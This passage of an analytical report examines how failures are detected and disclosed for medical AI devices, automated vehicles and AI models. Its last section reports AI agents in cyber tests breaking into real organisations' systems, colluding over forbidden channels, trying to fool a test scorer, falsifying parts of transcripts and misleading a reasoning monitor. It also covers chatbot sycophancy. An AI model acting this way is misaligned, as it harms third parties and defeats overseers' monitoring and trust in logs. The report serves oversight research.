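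Part of the disclosure lag is easier to measure, because a manufacturer's reporting deadline starts when it learns of an event. HealthDay's *Considerable Proportion of Medical Device Adverse Events Reported Late* (2025) describes a study in *The BMJ* by Alexander Everhart and colleagues. In 9.1% of cases, the manufacturer reported the event after 180 days, although the normal limit is 30. These figures cover all medical devices and exclude the time before the manufacturer learned of the problem.

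### Whether reports give early warning

If MAUDE reports usually came before a recall, a regulator could use them to spot a faulty device early. Ren and colleagues searched MAUDE and the websites of 18 European regulators for each of their 903 devices:

| Where the device had an entry | Devices | Recalled |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MAUDE only | 36 | 6 |
| European notices only | 25 | 7 |
| Both | 16 | 8 |
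| Neither | 826 | 22 |

Of the 43 recalled devices, 22 had no entry in either source. The other 21 had at least one, but it may have appeared after the recall, because the search covered everything published up to 31 August 2024 and Ren and colleagues do not give the order of events. The search therefore found a public warning before the recall for at most 21 devices.

The true number is probably lower. A European notice announces the maker's own corrective action, so if a device is sold in both markets, the notice and the American recall may come from the same decision. MAUDE alone had entries for 14 of the 43 recalled devices (33%), and some of those reports may have come in after publicity about the recall. But the researchers matched entries by maker and device name, so they may have missed reports filed under a different name.

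Makers recalled 27% of the devices with a MAUDE entry (14 of 52), compared with 2.7% of those with no entry in either source. But heavy use leads to more reports and probably more recalls, so this gap does not show that reports predict recalls. The same caution applies to the model's hazard ratio of 4.28 (interval 1.01 to 13.10) for devices that appear only in European notices. The model treats a notice as a fixed feature of the device from the day of authorisation, even if the maker issued it years later.

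A proper test would use only the reports that existed at a given date and check which devices were later recalled. Slivinskis, Maluli and Broder (2024), in *A Machine Learning Algorithm to Predict Medical Device Recall*, tried this for medical devices in general, using Google searches and medical publications instead of MAUDE reports. They trained an algorithm on 400 devices and tested it on another 100. It identified 15 of the 20 recalled devices using only data from at least a year before the recall, and wrongly flagged none of the other 80.

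These results would be worse in practice, because a fifth of the test devices had a recall, far more than a regulator would see in a normal year. The test included only 80 unrecalled devices, so the true false alarm rate among such devices could be as high as 5%. At that rate, if one device in a hundred had a recall in the following year, there would be six or seven false alarms for every correct one. Some help with sorting reports would still be useful, because the FDA receives about a million a year. Slivinskis and colleagues began the project after reporting repeated catheter problems to the agency and, to their knowledge, receiving only written acknowledgments.

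### What the reports say about AI

Few adverse event reports concern AI. *Tracking the Presence of Software as a Medical Device* found 215 reports from 2015 to 2019 under product codes for stand-alone medical software, out of 5.1 million for all devices. Babic and colleagues linked 943 reports from 2010 to 2023 to AI devices. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) examined 691 devices and found 489 reports, which involved only 36 of the devices.

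The reports that Babic and colleagues studied are also concentrated in a few products. A bioMérieux system that identifies microbes accounts for 319 of them and DarioHealth's blood glucose monitor for 275, together 63%. The four largest of the 20 product codes in their breakdown hold 776 reports, or 82%, which does not support their statement that fewer than five devices account for over 98%. Either way, any average for "AI devices" in MAUDE mostly describes a handful of products.

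Products with many reports are not necessarily worse than others. Babic and colleagues point out that their makers may be more diligent about reporting, and that nobody knows how often each device is used. The FDA's list shows how many products are authorised, but measuring exposure requires the number of scans or tests. A product with few reports may still have a serious fault. A platform for monitoring patients remotely had only two, and both were reports that it had failed to send emergency alerts to the right people.

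Reports about AI devices seldom describe a fault in the AI. Macquarie University's *AI enabled medical devices raise safety concerns* summarises an analysis of 266 safety events from six years of MAUDE. In 82% of them, the problem was in acquiring the data that the AI needed, while 11%, or about 29 events, involved the device itself, including its algorithms. Human factors contributed proportionally more than technical problems to the events that harmed patients.

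Some reports are misleading about cause. Two of Babic's 943 reports record a death, both among users of the glucose monitor. In one, the caller made clear that the death was unrelated to the device, and in the other nothing indicated that the device was involved. Another report, filed as an injury, concerns a patient who needed urgent treatment after a negative HeartFlow heart analysis, but the company traced the false result to a human analyst's mistake. Anyone who treated every reported death or injury as an AI failure would count all three cases. A count of reported deaths can also be too low, because makers often file deaths as injuries or malfunctions, according to MedTech Dive.

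Missing details make attribution harder. None of the 943 reports gives the location of the event, and 73% do not show whether the person reporting was a health professional, compared with 43% of reports on devices in general. Makers can't always fill the gaps; in one report, DarioHealth noted that the user had refused to help with troubleshooting.

Some entries also cover more than one event. Kenner (2026), in *Medical device makers have gotten worse at disclosing when their products harm*, describes a *BMJ* study of summary reports, in which a maker groups events together. The FDA announced the end of one such programme in 2019 but kept allowing summaries through exemptions it never published. Makers identified no problem with the device or its use in 57% of the summaries. In another 11%, they wrongly reported a single event, which hid nearly 12,000 events. The study covers all kinds of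 devices, but AI devices are open to the same problem. Ren and colleagues list 552 of 903 AI devices as eligible for summary reports of certain malfunctions, including 37 of the 43 with a recall.

Because so much is missing, the capture rate for AI devices is unknown. *From model failure to system harm*, a review from September 2026, concludes that no estimate of harm from medical AI in the literature has a proper denominator.

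### Failures that the system misses

MAUDE collects reports of individual cases, and some AI errors can't be seen in a single case. Babic and colleagues give the example of a device that tells a patient there is an 80% chance of a disease. If the patient turns out to be healthy, the estimate may still be right, because it also implies a 20% chance of being healthy. If the device gives the same estimate to 100 patients and only 30 are ill, it is badly wrong, but a doctor who sees only one of those patients has nothing to report.

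Adverse event reports are also likely to miss drift, a gradual decline in a tool's performance. The patients may change, or the relationship between their characteristics and the disease may, for example when a hospital in California adopts a tool developed in New York. Each wrong answer looks like an ordinary misjudgement, so the decline can be detected only by comparing many predictions with what later happened. Drift is not an "adverse event" under the FDA's rules, so makers have no category in which to report it. Doctors may also stop using a tool because they find it unhelpful, and hardly anyone would report that as a malfunction.

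Wrong outputs do sometimes lead to recalls, as the 109 recall events for diagnostic or measurement errors show. Those errors probably came from faults that the manufacturer could reproduce and correct, such as a programming error that gives the same wrong measurement every time. An algorithm that misses slightly more tumours than it used to is much less likely to be recalled.

Researchers would need patients' later diagnoses to detect such a decline. An editorial quoted in BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns* (2025) calls for active surveillance based on data from routine care, with MAUDE as a supplement. Active surveillance would find errors without waiting for someone to report them, much as an audit of reference lists does for scientific papers.

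Failures can also be missing from recall data when makers fix them through software updates. A maker that corrects a device to reduce a health risk must report the correction to the FDA, but the maker is the first to judge whether an update does that. If it treats the update as routine maintenance, no recall appears. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their count leaves out updates that makers did not label as recalls.

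Makers may fix many faults through software updates without a recall. *From model failure to system harm* cites a 2026 analysis in which 44.9% of the FDA-authorised radiology AI devices had received new software versions. In Ren's data, makers had recalled 4.3% of radiology devices. Most updates probably add features or keep the software compatible with other equipment. Some will have fixed wrong results, but outsiders can't tell these from the other updates.

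Makers can also agree on future changes with the FDA in advance through a predetermined change-control plan, which, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Neurology* (2026), allows specified modifications while preserving regulatory oversight. This is a sensible way to keep a model up to date, but it could make recall counts even less useful if makers repair declining models through planned updates. A product can also leave the market without a recall. Dubin and colleagues mention Essure, a sterilisation implant that Bayer withdrew voluntarily after major safety concerns.

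### Changes at the FDA in 2026

By mid-March 2026, the FDA had launched a single platform for analysing adverse event reports, according to AuntMinnie. This should make the reports easier to search and compare, but it can't supply dates and locations missing from them. The agency also put AI among its priorities for new guidance in fiscal year 2027 (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*).

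Federal agencies now write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" under an executive order from September 2026, according to a banner on the FDA's recall pages. Anyone who counts AI recalls by keyword will need to search for both terms, or the number will appear to fall in late 2026.

In April, the FDA rejected arguments for exempting radiology AI from 510(k) clearance. AuntMinnie reports that the agency did not accept a broad claim that users can detect problems with a device's performance. MAUDE, the FDA's database of adverse event reports, depends on users detecting such problems, because a maker usually learns of a wrong result only if a user recognises it and complains.

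## Recalls and crash reports for automated vehicles

A self-driving car's sensors record its crashes, so the company running it relies less on users' complaints than a medical device maker does. In the United States, companies must report many of these crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, which can also press for a recall. California also collects mileage, which allows crash rates to be calculated for some fleets. No other use of AI has as complete a system for measuring failures, although the reports still miss a good deal.

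### Federal crash reports

NHTSA has required crash reports since 2021 under a standing order. The current version, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on 16 June 2025. It covers automated driving systems and Level 2 driver-assistance systems. An automated driving system (Levels 3 to 5 on the industry's scale), such as the one in Waymo's robotaxis, does all of the driving in at least some conditions. A Level 2 system, such as Tesla's Autopilot, steers and controls the speed while a human driver remains responsible.

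A crash falls under the order if the system was on at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until its end. The deadline then depends on the damage and the level of automation:

| Result of the crash | Automated driving (Levels 3–5) | Driver assistance (Level 2) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Death, a trip to hospital, an airbag deployment, or a collision with a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user | 5 days | 5 days |
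| None of these, but a vehicle needs towing | 5 days | No report |
| Only property damage, probably over $1,000 | 15th of the next month | No report |
| Less damage, but the car hit something or was the only vehicle involved | 15th of the next month | No report |
| Less damage, and another vehicle hit the car | No report | No report |

The five days start when the company receives notice of the crash. Notice can come from any source, including a news story or a lawsuit, and the company must report even if it has not verified the facts. The order therefore limits the disclosure lag but not the detection lag. A company that reports late or untruthfully risks a penalty of up to $27,874 per violation per day, capped at about $139 million for a related series of violations.

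The 2025 amendment added the $1,000 threshold, removed a one-day deadline for some crashes, and ended monthly reports from companies with no crashes to report. Consumer Reports, an American consumer organisation, was glad that the programme survived but objected that the new version dropped some reports and did little about underreporting.

In May 2026 NHTSA decided to leave the order unchanged, and it plans to make the order a permanent regulation. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) explains that the order is meant to give early warning of defects, not to support "apples-to-apples" comparisons between technologies. NHTSA therefore rejected requests to collect mileage. It also declined to require reports of near misses because they would create extra work for companies.

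The early warning does work for some crashes. In January 2026 a Waymo car struck a child near a school, and the company's mandatory report prompted NHTSA to open an investigation on 28 January, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026).

### California's collision and mileage reports

Until April 2026, California's own rule gave companies ten days to report any collision, however slight, that caused property damage, injury or death (California Code of Regulations, *Reporting Collisions*). These are the reports that Abraham and colleagues compared with press-based data. The rule applied only to vehicles on a testing permit, as did the requirement to report mileage once a year. Companies with a deployment permit, which lets them carry paying passengers, did not have to send crash reports to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), but they did so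 anyway.

The exemption covered most of the driving. From 2023 to September 2025, Waymo's cars covered 61.5 million miles, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). All companies with testing permits combined drove about 9 million test miles in the year to November 2025.

New rules replaced the ten-day reports on 28 April 2026. Companies with any type of permit must now give the DMV the full federal crash report by the federal deadlines. California DMV's *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* keeps this duty in force even if NHTSA scraps its order. Companies must also report when they had no collisions, so the DMV can distinguish a period without collisions from a missing report. NHTSA dropped this requirement in 2025. Mileage reports are now due monthly for test vehicles and quarterly for deployed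 ones, with the first quarterly reports due by 30 September 2026, according to California DMV's *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026).

The DMV also dropped its best-known statistic, the number of disengagements, or times a test vehicle left autonomous mode. Its *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that disengagement reports gave little insight into safety because they included precautionary and routine interventions. Companies now report system failures that force a test driver to take over. They also report hard braking by test vehicles on roads with a speed limit of at least 35 mph, which is a rough measure of near misses.

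Another new report covers immobilizations, in which a driverless car stops in a traffic lane and a person has to drive or retrieve it. The DMV previously heard of these only through social media and the news. In January 2023 San Francisco's transportation authority used emergency calls to document such stops, but warned that it was probably seeing only a fraction of them. Most of the calls concerned stops late at night, when few people were out to notice, and many people would not think to call 911 about a stationary car.

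Since July 2026, police officers have also been able to issue a notice when they see a driverless car break a traffic law. The company has 72 hours to send the notice to the DMV, or 24 if the officer marks it as a priority. The notice is an official record of dangerous driving that did not end in a crash, which the federal order does not require companies to report.

### How a software recall works

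In an ordinary recall, the manufacturer writes to owners, who take their cars to a dealer for repair. Waymo owns all its robotaxis and updates them remotely, so it has no outside owners to notify and can finish the repair before it declares a recall. Its filings describe an internal Field Safety Committee, which reviews events and can restrict where the cars drive or order an urgent update, and an internal Safety Board, which then decides whether the problem requires a recall. The company reports that decision to NHTSA.

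The filings include a chronology, so it is possible to calculate how long each recall took:

| Problem | First known event | Who noticed | First action on the fleet | Report to NHTSA | Lag | Vehicles |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Passing stopped school buses | 22 September 2025 | Waymo's monitoring, a TV station, cameras on school buses | Update from 5 November | 10 December 2025 | 79 days | 3,067 |
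| Entering freeway construction zones | 11 April 2026 | Not stated for the first events; a rider posted about one in May | Freeway limits after 20 April | 12 June 2026 | 62 days | 3,871 |
| Driving into flooded roads | 20 April 2026 | Not stated | Limits on where cars drive, same day | 1 May 2026 | 11 days | 3,791 |
| Entering closed freeway lanes | 1 October 2026 at the earliest | Not stated | Update on 6 November | 19 November 2026 | Up to 49 days | 4,488 |

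The details of the first three recalls come from NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Reports* 25E084 (2025), 26E035 (2026) and 26E026 (2026). *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) gives the dates for the fourth. The rider's post is from SFist (2026).

The date printed on a filing can be later than the date of the original report. The published construction-zone report is dated 2 July, but NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026), a letter acknowledging the recall, dates Waymo's original report to 12 June. Using the later date would lengthen the lag from 62 days to 82. A similar letter, NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), dates the flood report to 1 May, five days before the date on the published version. The school-bus lag uses the date on the filing, so it may be a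 few days too long.

Waymo filed another recall on 19 November for cars that failed to stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand. Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* counts the construction-zone recall as the company's sixth, so the two November recalls bring the total to at least eight. Earlier recalls concerned towed vehicles and low-speed collisions with objects such as gates and utility poles.

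The number of vehicles in a software recall is a poor measure of how often the fault occurred. All the affected cars run the same software, so Waymo reported in each of the three filings that 100% had the defect. The flood recall covered 3,791 cars after one empty car drove into high water. Another company, Pony.ai, recalled only three vehicles after one of its test cars hit a road divider and a traffic sign in 2021.

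The lag also depends on what counts as a single defect. In June 2026 Waymo updated its cars to recognise freeway construction zones better and give them higher priority. Cars nevertheless entered closed freeway lanes eight times between 1 October and 6 November. Waymo sent out another update on 6 November, and three more cars drove into closed lanes on 9 November. If the two freeway recalls concern the same underlying problem, the second recall came 222 days after the first known event, and at least two updates had failed to solve the problem.

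California's DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways days before the November recalls (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways*). Before April the department could only suspend or revoke a whole permit, but it can now restrict the kind of road a company uses. Waymo then stopped freeway trips nationwide, which is also the recall's interim remedy (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). Rivers also mentions Waymo's claim that its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. The recalls are consistent with this claim, since none of the eleven closed-lane events led to a collision, but they show that cars with a low crash rate can still repeatedly drive dangerously.

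### Waymo and the school buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has its stop arm out. Waymo's cars stopped, but some drove on too early. The company traced this to a software release dated 20 August 2025 that changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. The release reached most of the fleet in mid-September. The cars already had a feature for getting out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. After the release, the software sometimes treated a stopped Waymo car as blocking the school bus and moved the car forward.

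Waymo dates the first known event to 22 September and told NHTSA that it had identified the event through its own monitoring. The public found out from television when WXIA-TV in Atlanta broadcast a video that month of a Waymo car driving around a school bus, as Michigan Public (2025) reports. Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* also dates the Atlanta incident to 22 September, so this was probably the same event. The federal order did not require a report because there was no collision, and NHTSA opened its investigation in October based on the media coverage.

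One video showed that the fault existed, but not how common it was. The school district in Austin, Texas, had better evidence because its buses carry cameras, which recorded at least 19 cases after the school year began in August, according to Good Morning America. The district was independent of Waymo and could date each case, which made it possible to check whether the repair had worked.

Waymo's software updates did not fully fix the problem. Waymo wrote to the district on 5 November that the updates were in place or on their way, and installed them across the fleet between that day and 17 November. Five of the 19 cases came after the letter. Some of those cars may not yet have had the update, but Austin officials counted at least three incidents after 17 November, when every car had it, according to The Washington Times (2025). There are too few cases to tell whether the update made the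 failures rarer, and doing so would also require knowing how often Waymo cars met a stopped school bus.

In its December recall report, Waymo lists 12 citations related to the fault, the last on 14 November, and gives the November update as the remedy. The report does not mention the later Austin cases, which may have had a different cause, so someone who read only the report would think the problem was over.

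### Cruise and the missing twenty feet

Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, was having problems before its most serious crash. In August 2023, days after California's utilities regulator let it offer paid rides around the clock, its cars blocked emergency responders and one collided with a fire engine. The state's DMV persuaded the company to halve its fleet.

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car and fled. The Cruise car hit the pedestrian and stopped, then moved again and dragged the pedestrian 20 feet. Cruise's reports to NHTSA described the collision but omitted the dragging. According to the California State Assembly's account, the company also allegedly paused the video before the dragging when it presented the crash to officials.

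Cruise lost its California permits for driverless testing and deployment and never regained them. In September 2024 it agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million over the incomplete reports, and that November it accepted a $500,000 criminal fine for giving federal investigators a false report. The NHTSA penalty is about 1% of the current maximum under the standing order. Losing the permits probably cost Cruise far more, and General Motors later stopped funding the robotaxi service.

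The case showed how much the federal system relies on companies to describe their own crashes. NHTSA compares reports with police records, news coverage and complaints, but in May 2026 it rejected proposals for independent verification, arguing that this would delay the reports and add to the burden on companies. California's DMV can demand video and sensor data, but the rules only require companies to store sensor data from the 30 seconds before a collision. In the Cruise crash, the car dragged the pedestrian after the collision, so a recording that ended at the impact would have omitted the dragging, as the company's report did.

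### What still distorts the counts

The maker of a car that was driving itself must report a crash within five days even if the car only hit a parked van and needed towing, with nobody hurt and no airbag deployed. If the car was using driver assistance, its maker need not report the same crash. NHTSA expects about 5,425 crash reports a year for automated driving and 3,704 for driver assistance, but nearly half of the expected automated-driving reports (2,615) are for minor crashes that makers of driver assistance never have to report. The estimate for automated driving also looks high, because companies reported only 927 such crashes in the year before June 2026. According to NHTSA, companies have sometimes confused the two categories.

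Makers of driver-assistance systems may also learn of crashes later than robotaxi companies, which monitor their own fleets. A carmaker may have to wait for a customer's complaint unless its cars transmit crash data. Cars that transmit this data will therefore tend to produce more reports.

Most reported crashes are minor. From 2021 to mid-2026, companies reported 218 automated-driving crashes with injuries and two deaths. Only seven of the 218 involved serious injuries. California, Arizona and Texas alone account for 2,024 reported crashes, so fewer than 11% of all reports involved an injury or death. A company's total can therefore rise or fall without any change in the number of people hurt.

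The 2025 threshold excludes many cases in which another vehicle lightly hits a stationary robotaxi. This seems sensible because the robotaxi is rarely to blame, but it can also hide crashes in which the robotaxi braked too sharply and the driver behind hit it. Rear-end collisions made up 58% of the autonomous-vehicle crashes reported to California's DMV from 2018 to 2022. Several such collisions led NHTSA to investigate Cruise for hard braking, and the company recalled its software. The new threshold also makes crash counts from before and after June 2025 hard to compare, since any fall in minor crashes may come from the rule.

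The public data often make it hard to tell what happened in a crash, because companies can ask NHTSA to keep three items confidential: the version of the automation system, whether the car was in conditions it was designed for, and the written narrative. NHTSA publishes the reports every month with these items redacted where companies claim confidentiality, and it cannot share the redacted material with state governments. California avoids this restriction by requiring companies to submit the full report directly to the state, which helps its DMV but not researchers who rely on the federal data.

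The largest gap is mileage data. NHTSA collects none under the order, and the older California figures cover 61.5 million miles driven by Waymo alone, starting in 2023. The 1,352 California crashes in the federal data cover every company since 2021, so dividing them by Waymo's miles would give a meaningless rate. The new monthly and quarterly reports should make it possible to calculate a crash rate for each company, but not for driver assistance, which California's definition of an autonomous vehicle excludes. NHTSA can ask a carmaker for these systems' mileage during an investigation, but by then it already suspects a defect.

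## Withdrawals and incident disclosures by AI developers

Like robotaxi companies, developers of chatbots and AI agents log what their systems do. They could use these logs to find most failures before anyone else does. Some new laws cover the most serious events, but developers otherwise choose what to tell the public, and outsiders see the logs only by invitation.

### From a quiet fix to a shutdown

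O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, listed what a developer can do when a model turns out to be dangerous after release. The list has five groups of measures, which a developer can combine. It applies only to models that people use through the developer's own service, because a developer can't restrict a model that others have already downloaded. The paper advises developers to notify their customers. If a developer kept quiet, outsiders would notice some measures much more than others:

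| Group of measures | Example | What outsiders would probably notice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Restrictions on users | Blocking an account | Nothing, apart from the blocked user |
| Limits on access | Capping the number of prompts per hour | The cap, but not the reason for it |
| Restrictions on capabilities | Filtering out dangerous answers | Sometimes a change in the answers |
| Restrictions on uses | Banning high-stakes applications | A new line in the terms of use |
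| Shutdown | Taking the model off the market | That the model has gone |

A developer can also repair the fault, for example by retraining the model, changing its standing instructions (the system prompt) or rolling it back to an earlier version. These repairs may leave no public trace. In December 2024, Anthropic found that its software sometimes discarded the most likely next word while Claude was writing an answer, and installed a workaround. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* described the workaround nine months later, after removing it had exposed a worse bug. If the removal had gone smoothly, the public might never have heard of either bug.

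Complete withdrawals are easy to notice. Microsoft shut down its chatbot Tay after 16 hours because of toxic posts, and Meta pulled Galactica, which invented facts, after three days. O'Brien and colleagues worry that companies will hesitate longer to withdraw a model once other businesses have built products on it, since a shutdown could break those products and send customers to competitors. If so, the number of withdrawals could fall as AI use spreads, even if models fail just as often.

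### Four failures in released products

Developers have published dated accounts of several failures in products that people were using at the time:

| Product | Faulty change | Outside complaints | First public acknowledgement | Fix | Full explanation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 24–25 April 2025 | Soon after release | By 30 April | New instructions on 27 April, rollback from 28 April | 2 May |
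| Grok | 7 July 2025 | By 8 July | 8 July | Replies switched off after 16 hours | 12 July |
| Claude | 5, 25 and 26 August 2025 | Early August | By 9 September | From 2 September | 17 September |
| Claude Code | 4 March, 26 March and 16 April 2026 | Early March | Not stated | 7, 10 and 20 April | 23 April |

The April 2025 update to GPT-4o, a model in OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT, made it flatter users and agree with them too readily, even when they were angry or about to act impulsively. This behavior is usually called sycophancy. Some of OpenAI's testers had felt before the launch that the model was slightly off, according to the company's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company had no specific test for sycophancy, and it released the update because its other tests looked good and a small group of users had liked the model.

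After the launch, OpenAI monitored usage data and user feedback for two days before concluding that the model was misbehaving. Its account does not separate what staff noticed from what users reported, but Constellation Research's *OpenAI delivers postmortem on GPT-4o's sycophancy* (2025) notes that users soon pointed out the flattery. OpenAI had not announced the update because it expected the change to be subtle, so users had little information to explain what they were seeing.

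Press interest may have helped prompt an explanation. The programmer Willison (2025) found OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the first post about the rollback, "relatively thin", and had already heard from several journalists who wanted to write about the problem. The rollback is a single public record, although ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to the post.

Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, failed more visibly because it answers posts in public on the social network X. An update at about 11 pm Pacific time on 7 July 2025 restored some outdated instructions, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. Grok then posted antisemitic remarks, including praise for Hitler. *Musk's Grok chatbot at the center of antisemitic scandal* (Burke, 2025) reports complaints from X users and the Anti-Defamation League, an American group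 that campaigns against antisemitism.

xAI has given two versions of who noticed. On 8 July, Grok's account on X thanked "the millions of users on X" for helping the company to identify problems quickly, as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025). In its explanation of 12 July, part of which Willison (2025) reproduces, xAI wrote that it had "observed undesired responses" that morning. Both can be true if xAI observed the responses by reading complaints, but the July 12 wording makes the company look more vigilant.

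Users also noticed first when bugs degraded Claude's answers in August 2025, and Anthropic took weeks to confirm a problem. On 5 August it began sending about 0.8% of requests for its Claude Sonnet 4 model to the wrong servers. Complaints started early that month, but Anthropic could not tell them apart from the usual variation in feedback. A routine change on 29 August made the problem much worse, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers. By then Anthropic had introduced two more bugs, one of which occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers.

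Anthropic's privacy rules limited how much its logs helped, because they restrict when engineers can read conversations, especially those that users have not sent in as feedback. Its automated tests also missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. As the investigation went on, the number of disclosed bugs rose from two in the 9 September status notice, *Model output quality* (2025), to three in the postmortem eight days later.

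Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces a run of complaints in 2026 about Claude Code, its programming tool, to three changes. On 4 March Anthropic reduced the default amount of reasoning to make the tool faster. A bug introduced on 26 March made Claude forget its earlier reasoning, and an instruction added on 16 April to keep answers short made its code worse. Anthropic began looking into complaints in early March but at first could not reproduce the problems. Its own tests showed that the April instruction caused a 3% drop on one evaluation, but it ran those tests because users had complained. The 4 March change was a deliberate trade-off that Anthropic later reversed, so it is debatable whether it was a failure.

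The time from the earliest faulty change to the full explanation was 5 days for Grok, 8 for GPT-4o, 43 for Claude and 50 for Claude Code. Much of the difference is probably due to how visible the faults were. Anyone on X could read Grok's posts, whereas a bug that affects one request in 125 looks like an isolated error to each user who encounters it. These figures are a poor guide to the usual delay, because developers chose to explain these four cases in detail. Anthropic said in its 2025 postmortem that it doesn't normally publish so much about its infrastructure.

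O'Brien and colleagues also recommend that developers consider refunds or other remedies. In April 2026 Anthropic reset usage limits for all subscribers, whether or not the faults had affected them. As with the chatbots' wrong answers about voting, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI mentions contacting people who had received bad answers.

### AI agents that entered outside systems during tests

The most serious disclosures of 2026 concerned tests of how well models could attack computer systems, rather than ordinary deployment. Developers ran the models without many of the safeguards in their public products. The models were supposed to attack only targets set up for the tests, but they entered the systems of real organisations. These incidents show how well developers notice failures recorded in their own logs, but they can't show how often a released product fails.

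In July 2026, OpenAI's agents spent several days inside the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Hugging Face was the first to detect the intrusion, with the help of its own AI monitoring, and announced it later that week, on 16 July, in *Security incident disclosure* (2026). At that point it did not know whose model was responsible. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the intrusion had affected its own data, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*.

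After an alert on 19 July, OpenAI traced unusual activity in its own systems to its agents. On 20 July, it connected the agents to the intrusion at Hugging Face, about nine days after they had gained access. OpenAI (2026) wrote in its first public statement, on 21 July, that its security team had discovered the activity internally. This was accurate but incomplete, and a reader could easily have concluded that OpenAI had caught the intrusion promptly and without help.

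OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published on 26 August, gives a fuller and less flattering chronology. In late May an internal team had already seen an agent using an unauthorised message board, as well as instances of forbidden internet access. The managers who handled a related security incident in early July did not know how significant this was, and the tests resumed. OpenAI now accepts that some early signals should have prompted a faster response. The disclosure lag was one day if counted from 20 July, but nearly eight weeks if counted from late May, when someone at OpenAI had noticed a problem.

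OpenAI already had software that scans its models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but had not used it on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face. The company now requires such monitoring for tests in which its most capable models use tools. It expects staff to pause the activity after the most severe alerts unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

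The single public incident also includes more than one intrusion. In a 28 July update, OpenAI disclosed that the agents had used four accounts on four other services and its models had accessed a few more accounts during other tests.

### What outside investigators added

OpenAI asked METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to examine the agents' behaviour. Three investigators spent six days at the company. They worked from more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another, and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning.

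METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) changed the explanation of why AI agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI first said the agents were trying to steal the solutions to a test. METR found that the agents had already worked out how to produce the answers, and that they entered Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. About 1,200 agents had communicated with one another against the rules, and some 700 of them took part in the attack.

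METR also found that agents had falsified small parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. Although the falsifications were minor, they weaken the assumption that a developer's logs are reliable, because a capable system may be able to alter the evidence of its own failure.

The investigation left OpenAI's account of who noticed what, and when, largely unchecked. OpenAI set the scope, which excluded the events of May, the later intrusion into its own systems and the company's response. OpenAI could also redact non-public information, though METR says the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions except where noted. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000. It stands by its findings, but acknowledges that concern about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future influenced some of its decisions during drafting.

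Hugging Face's report is a better check on the timing because it comes from the victim. It is 23 pages long (Fortune, 2026). Forlini notes that it contains code and evidence from Hugging Face's systems, while OpenAI's 37-page report is almost all text and omits the instructions the agents received.

### Anthropic's four incidents, and later cases

Prompted by OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic began reviewing 141,006 test runs on 23 July 2026. By the next day it had identified three incidents in which Claude had entered the systems of real organisations. The earliest dated from April, about three months before it was detected. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company notified the organisations on 27 July. Anthropic told the public on 30 July. The two organisations it had managed to reach had not noticed the incidents,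 which might never have been discovered without the review.

The search missed an incident from January. Anthropic found it in August while gathering transcripts to share with METR for an outside investigation that had not yet begun. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, using software to select 9.2 million for Claude to review. This search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. Anthropic disclosed the January incident on 9 September, along with an agreement that gives METR wide access to transcripts and staff for an initial eight weeks.

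The September account also revised Anthropic's July explanation that the incidents were mainly an operational failure: a misconfiguration had left the tests connected to the internet, and Claude, having been told they were not, believed that its targets were simulated. By September, Anthropic thought that Claude had tended to explain away good evidence that the targets were real, and it regretted making strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on Claude's own statements. The quick disclosure was still worthwhile because it let the affected organisations respond and encouraged other developers to search their logs, but the causes given in an early disclosure are best treated as provisional.

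Better monitoring may not catch every such case. Anthropic tested its new monitors on the three July incidents and found that those designed to block actions as they happen would reliably catch the behaviour. But a monitor that reviews the model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the most worrying incident, because Claude's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that the environment was simulated.

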